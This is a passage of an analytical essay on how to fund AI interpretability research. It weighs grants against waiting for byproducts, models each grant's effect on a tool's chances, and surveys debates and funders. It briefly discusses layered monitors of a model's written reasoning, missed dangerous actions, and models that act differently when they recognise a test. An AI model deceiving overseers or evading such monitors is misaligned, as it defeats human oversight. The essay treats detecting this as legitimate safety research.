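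It is less clear whether the newer tools are better tested. Anthropic tried natural language autoencoders on practical auditing tasks much sooner after their introduction than anyone did with sparse autoencoders. But the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce are still often wrong, and Anthropic asks readers to treat its monthly updates like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Using a tool in an audit doesn't validate it either, because auditors rarely know the right answer.

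The downsides of the new priorities may take years to appear. These teams now apply tools that came from earlier work. The logit lens dates from 2020, and the first experiments with sparse autoencoders on language models date from 2022. If safety teams do less of that early work, the effect on ready-to-use tools might not be visible until about 2029.

Others may continue the effort to explain whole networks. Goodfire, which depends on investors, is still working on it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a Goodfire result in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If so few activations matter at a time, explaining them all becomes a more realistic goal. According to the post, outsiders can't tell whether the same is true of models whose designs companies keep secret. thezvi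 quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks Goodfire's work on neurons may be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, but reports that interpretability researchers were much less excited.

### Tools that aren't in the table

All eight cases became well known, and a different selection would change the table. Casper co-wrote a 2022 survey of interpretability in which only four of the 21 topic subsections contained a significant amount of work by the safety community. In the table, by contrast, safety teams are the main source of at least one stage in six of the eight rows. Some of the difference arises because the survey came out before most of the work on sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. The rest probably reflects which tools people in AI safety discuss most.

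Attention maps would be an obvious ninth row. Translation researchers developed attention to improve translations, and it also produced a record of how much each word drew on the others. Academics used these records to study how language models handle grammar, and other academics soon questioned how much the records explained. Safety researchers had little involvement until later. Softmax linear units would be a very different row. Safety researchers made the adaptation, but nobody uses it because Anthropic gave up trying to build models without superposition.

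The table leaves out failed projects, so it can't show how often each source succeeds, which a funder would want to know. Suppose academics start 200 projects, of which six produce well-known tools, and safety teams start 20, of which four do. The table would list more academic tools, even though a safety project was nearly seven times as likely to succeed. If the safety teams had instead started 400 projects and still produced four well-known tools, their success rate would be a third of the academics', but the table would be the same.

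Approaches that seem to have failed are also sometimes revived. When sparse autoencoders became popular, most researchers gave up on explaining language models neuron by neuron. Goodfire has now returned to that approach with better tools and newer models. A table made in 2023 would have listed it as a failure.

Tools that nobody built are even harder to account for, because there is no record of how useful they would have been. The closest evidence comes from work that people could have done much earlier, such as the random-weights test for saliency maps. A test that nobody has thought of yet, or that nobody has a reason to fund, would not appear in the table.

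## Fund dedicated research or wait for byproducts

The history of well-known tools can't show how often such projects succeed, but a funder still has to choose. That choice should depend on how much the money would add to what would happen without it.

### Comparing a grant with waiting

Suppose a usable tool requires an idea, someone to adapt it to modern models, and someone to validate it on large ones. The chance of getting the tool is

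*P* = *p*(idea) × *p*(adaptation) × *p*(validation)

where each *p* is the chance that a stage succeeds once the earlier ones have. The numbers below are invented, and describe a tool that companies have little reason to develop.

| What the funder does | Idea | Adaptation | Validation | Chance of a usable tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waits | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 13.5% |
| Pays for ideas | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 14.9% |
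| Pays for adaptation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 21.6% |
| Pays for validation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 27.0% |
| Pays for adaptation and validation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 43.2% |

Funding ideas barely helps, because a good idea would probably appear anyway. Funding adaptation alone adds 8.1 percentage points, and funding validation alone adds 13.5. Funding both adds 29.7, more than the sum of the separate gains, because adaptation makes it more likely that there will be a method to validate.

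If companies want the tool for their own reasons, and waiting therefore gives chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the tool already has a 64.8% chance of appearing. A grant that raises the last two figures to 0.95 and 0.85 adds only about 8 percentage points. Chain-of-thought prompting was in roughly this position in 2022, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for large models were closer to the neglected tool in the table. A grant adds nearly four times as much to the neglected tool's chances, so a funder who backs whatever is most likely to succeed would choose the tool that the grant helps less.

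Costs can reverse that ranking. Each percentage point costs about $1.7 million for the neglected tool if it needs $50 million, but about $130,000 for the companies' tool if $1 million is enough to speed it up. The calculation should also include what other charities would fund, since a project that a larger foundation would have funded next month was going to happen anyway.

Timing can matter more than any of these figures. Suppose, again with invented dates, that a tool would do most of its good from 2028 to 2030, while companies are deciding how far to trust much more capable systems. A grant that moves its arrival from the start of 2031 to the start of 2029 gives users two of those three years. Moving it from 2034 to 2032 would do almost no good, and moving it from 2028 to 2026 would do little beyond allowing more testing.

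Besides saving money, waiting lets a funder see how a method works for others before paying for it. Anyone who held off on SAEs until 2025 learned their limits without funding the research. But this works only if other people go first. Potts thinks it may be reasonable to wait before investing heavily in any one kind of interpretability, but says that if he took that position, he would be hoping somebody else took the opposite one.

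### How much time is left

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it arrived that early, the diagnostic tool would come three to nine years too late.

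Amodei wanted more companies, academics and neuroscientists to work on the problem. He also wanted governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, and to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He thought export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Even the whole lead would not close the gap between his two forecasts, so faster research would have to close most of it. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The methods it published in 2026 are well short of that, since their descriptions of activations often include false claims.

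Amodei's argument is a good reason not to rely on the ordinary pace of research. But it doesn't justify more money for every slow project, because a short deadline also favours simple tools that are nearly ready. Amodei also has a commercial interest here. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage, especially where customers need explanations for decisions, and told competitors who disliked this to invest more themselves.

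Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. He argued that interpretability tools miss things, and that researchers can't easily prove a model contains no deception when they don't know how much they have overlooked. He also doubted that behavioural tests would be reliable enough for superintelligent systems. He therefore wanted several imperfect layers of defence, with interpretability as one of them.

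A new tool's value to a funder depends on what existing tools miss. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 20% of dangerous actions, and a probe misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, only 8% of the actions get past both. If the probe catches only actions that the monitor also catches, 20% still get through. So a mediocre tool can be worth funding if it catches actions that existing tools miss, and a funder can ask applicants to measure how many it catches.

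### Whether ambitious research deserves the money

Some of the harshest criticism of spending on interpretability comes from people who also want to reduce AI risk. In the AI Frontiers magazine article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that more than a decade of attempts to reverse-engineer models has produced roughly no returns. They want funders to scale this work down and to plan on the assumption that it will fail.

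The article argues, in part, that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

The rest of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is about interpretability's record. Besides the failures of saliency maps and SAEs, they cite a 2021 study of BERT. Researchers looked for the sentences that most activated a neuron and found a convincing pattern, but it vanished when they searched a different collection of text. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs one task. The components the team identified worked less well when the task's format changed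 slightly.

These examples are good evidence that validation is hard, which makes even funded research less likely to succeed, but they are weaker evidence for waiting. The article recommends Zou and colleagues' representation engineering, which works with patterns across many neurons at once. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit where Zou worked, so the dispute is mostly about which dedicated research to fund. The record has also improved since May 2025. Anthropic's audits have used steering, which fits the approach Hendrycks prefers, but also SAEs and attribution graphs. Researchers also traced Claude's Russian replies to faulty training data without a complete explanation of the model.

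Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends trying to understand networks fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares this to inspecting a running program with a debugger instead of adding print statements and guessing from their output. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a design change is about to break it.

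Gao cites simpler circuits as evidence that the work is progressing. The best-known circuit of 2022 had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in all. His team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, using a slightly stricter test of whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. However, the team trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. Gao thinks researchers could extend the technique to existing models, but his nearer-term goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

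One commenter replying to Gao objects that no person could hold all the detail in a large model, and that answering even one narrow question correctly would require knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter still wants ambitious research in the portfolio. Another supporter would call a research direction promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That is a reasonable standard for basic science, but a funder who applied it while sharing Amodei's 2025 forecast would be paying for a tool that arrives several years too late.

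The critic Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, compared the case for undirected science with Newton's and Darwin's work. He regards mechanistic interpretability as one of the few kinds of AI safety research that are reliably beneficial, because it seeks principles and not just fixes. His opponents answer that most progress comes from incremental work. One adds that scientific curiosity also produced the AI systems that worry everyone in the discussion.

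*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case using the history of the telescope. Venetian glassmakers perfected clear glass and sold spectacles, and in 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo built his own version and raised its magnification from about 3 times to 20. Venice's senators doubled his salary because the telescope let them see distant ships hours earlier. Then he pointed it at the sky, where nobody had any practical reason to look, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter.

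The story of Galileo's telescope supports both sides of the funding question. Astronomers got most of their instrument as a byproduct, since commerce supplied the lenses and the promise of military use helped pay for the work. But it took somebody who cared about the planets to use it to study them. A reader pointed out that Galileo had been thinking about these questions for years, and Bau agreed and revised his account. That long interest makes Galileo a poor example of research without a purpose.

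*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* (2026) borrows a compromise from Donald Stokes, a political scientist who studied how research leads to technology. On this view, researchers should start from a practical problem but try to understand it deeply, not just find something that works. A funder can apply this fairly easily. For example, it could fund research into why models behave differently when they recognise a test, and let the researchers choose the method. But such a grant can still fail if nobody checks the researchers' answer.

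Potts advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". He thinks interpretability hasn't yet come close to making AI safer, and that more improvements to models would win over sceptics and attract talented colleagues. If companies and science funders took more interest, safety charities could stop paying for some of the general methods, but they would still have to pay for tools that mainly benefit people outside the companies. If Potts's own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would still make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

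### Who pays now

Much more money is available now than in 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues trained the first SAEs on language models. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

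The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares the main private funders of AI safety. Many of its figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another. Its 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own, probably because the Bulletin counts a wider range of grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
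| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | Nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Only a fraction of this pays for interpretability. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, for example, announced in July 2026 (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026), went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on related experiments. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, leads it. Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed, and the rest depends on how well Resolution hires and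 how much computing it needs (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has a programme specifically for interpretability. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. The foundation asked for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in models. Coefficient Giving has an open call that covers interpretability and several other subjects. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, puts the call's expected budget at roughly $40 million.

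Governments contribute less than the largest charities. The AI Security Institute launched an international fund of over £15 million in July 2025 (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries, or roughly £450,000 each. Like Resolution's grant, this money is for alignment in general.

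The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. The defence research agency DARPA would lead it, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre. The plan also recommended prioritising these subjects in the next national strategy for AI research, but it didn't include a budget. The NSF supported the work described earlier, such as Khan and colleagues' study of interpretability agents, through ordinary research grants.

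AI companies pay for interpretability mainly through salaries and computing, so their spending doesn't appear in lists of grants. It may still be the field's most important funding, since their teams did most of the work on large models. But the companies can withdraw that support, as OpenAI did when it dissolved Sutskever and Leike's team in 2024.

Money is also no longer the tightest constraint everywhere. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. If a smaller donor funds a project that Coefficient Giving would have supported, the foundation can spend that money on something else, but this may do little if it lacks the staff to find another project. The donor will usually make more difference by funding a proposal that large foundations have overlooked, or by funding training for people who could run new projects.

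### What the money can buy

New ideas are cheap to fund. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a $143,000 grant in August 2023 that let a group called Timaeus start studying how structure develops inside networks during training. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a later $1,557,000 grant to Timaeus, and the group eventually merged with Resolution. One hundred grants the size of the first would cost $14.3 million, less than a tenth of what Resolution received, so a funder could afford many failures.

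A few successes can't prove the value of Manifund's programme without a count of the failures and some estimate of whether Timaeus would have found its first $143,000 elsewhere. Manifund argues that they can, but it was raising money when it told this story. Because other sciences supply many ideas for free, small grants for ideas make the most sense when few people outside AI safety have a reason to think about the problem.

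Adaptation costs more because it needs engineers and computing for months or years. A charity can pay for both, though it competes for staff with companies that can offer equity. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer but won't match the equity at leading AI companies. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) shows that other safety nonprofits can now raise large sums too. The main danger is paying for something a company would have built anyway. A funder can reduce this risk by asking whether the tool would help an engineer ship a better product, since that is what attracted capabilities researchers in the earlier cases.

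Independent validation usually costs much less than building a tool for a large model, but fewer people have a reason to do it. Gao, who works in the field, says that the strictest tests researchers can think of give every existing technique a score of zero, so researchers use weaker ones. A stricter test takes more work and produces a result that looks no more impressive than the last one, so nobody wants to write that paper. Gao hopes the field will learn to value rigour more. A funder can also pay for the paper directly, and a project of the size that Schmidt Sciences supports would often be enough.

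In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that testing against an objective task helps researchers avoid fooling themselves, but that a finding can be true and still be useless. Validators funded by such a grant should therefore check both whether a tool's output is correct and whether it helps with a real job more than the best simple alternative does. They shouldn't have built the tool or depend on its builders for their next contract. If a funder sets aside 10% of a $10 million development grant, a separate team has $1 million for these checks.

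Access to models is the hardest of the four to buy. Computing is part of it, and the Alignment Project offers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT. Public money can also give academics access to large open models. In 2024 the NSF awarded $9 million to Northeastern University, where Bau works, for a shared service that lets researchers study and change the activations of models too big for their own computers.

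Neither kind of support gives outside researchers access to the internals of Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 Astra. The companies have to agree to that, and a charity's money matters little to a business with billions in revenue. Charities can still pay outside auditors so that they don't depend on the company they are auditing, and can ask for access when a company joins a shared fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project will support a good deal of research, but the same researchers might learn more about OpenAI's models from a few weeks of access to their activations. Governments could make some outside access a condition of release, though Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability was too immature for the law to require particular tests. He proposed that companies disclose how they use interpretability, which would at least let funders see which checks nobody is doing.
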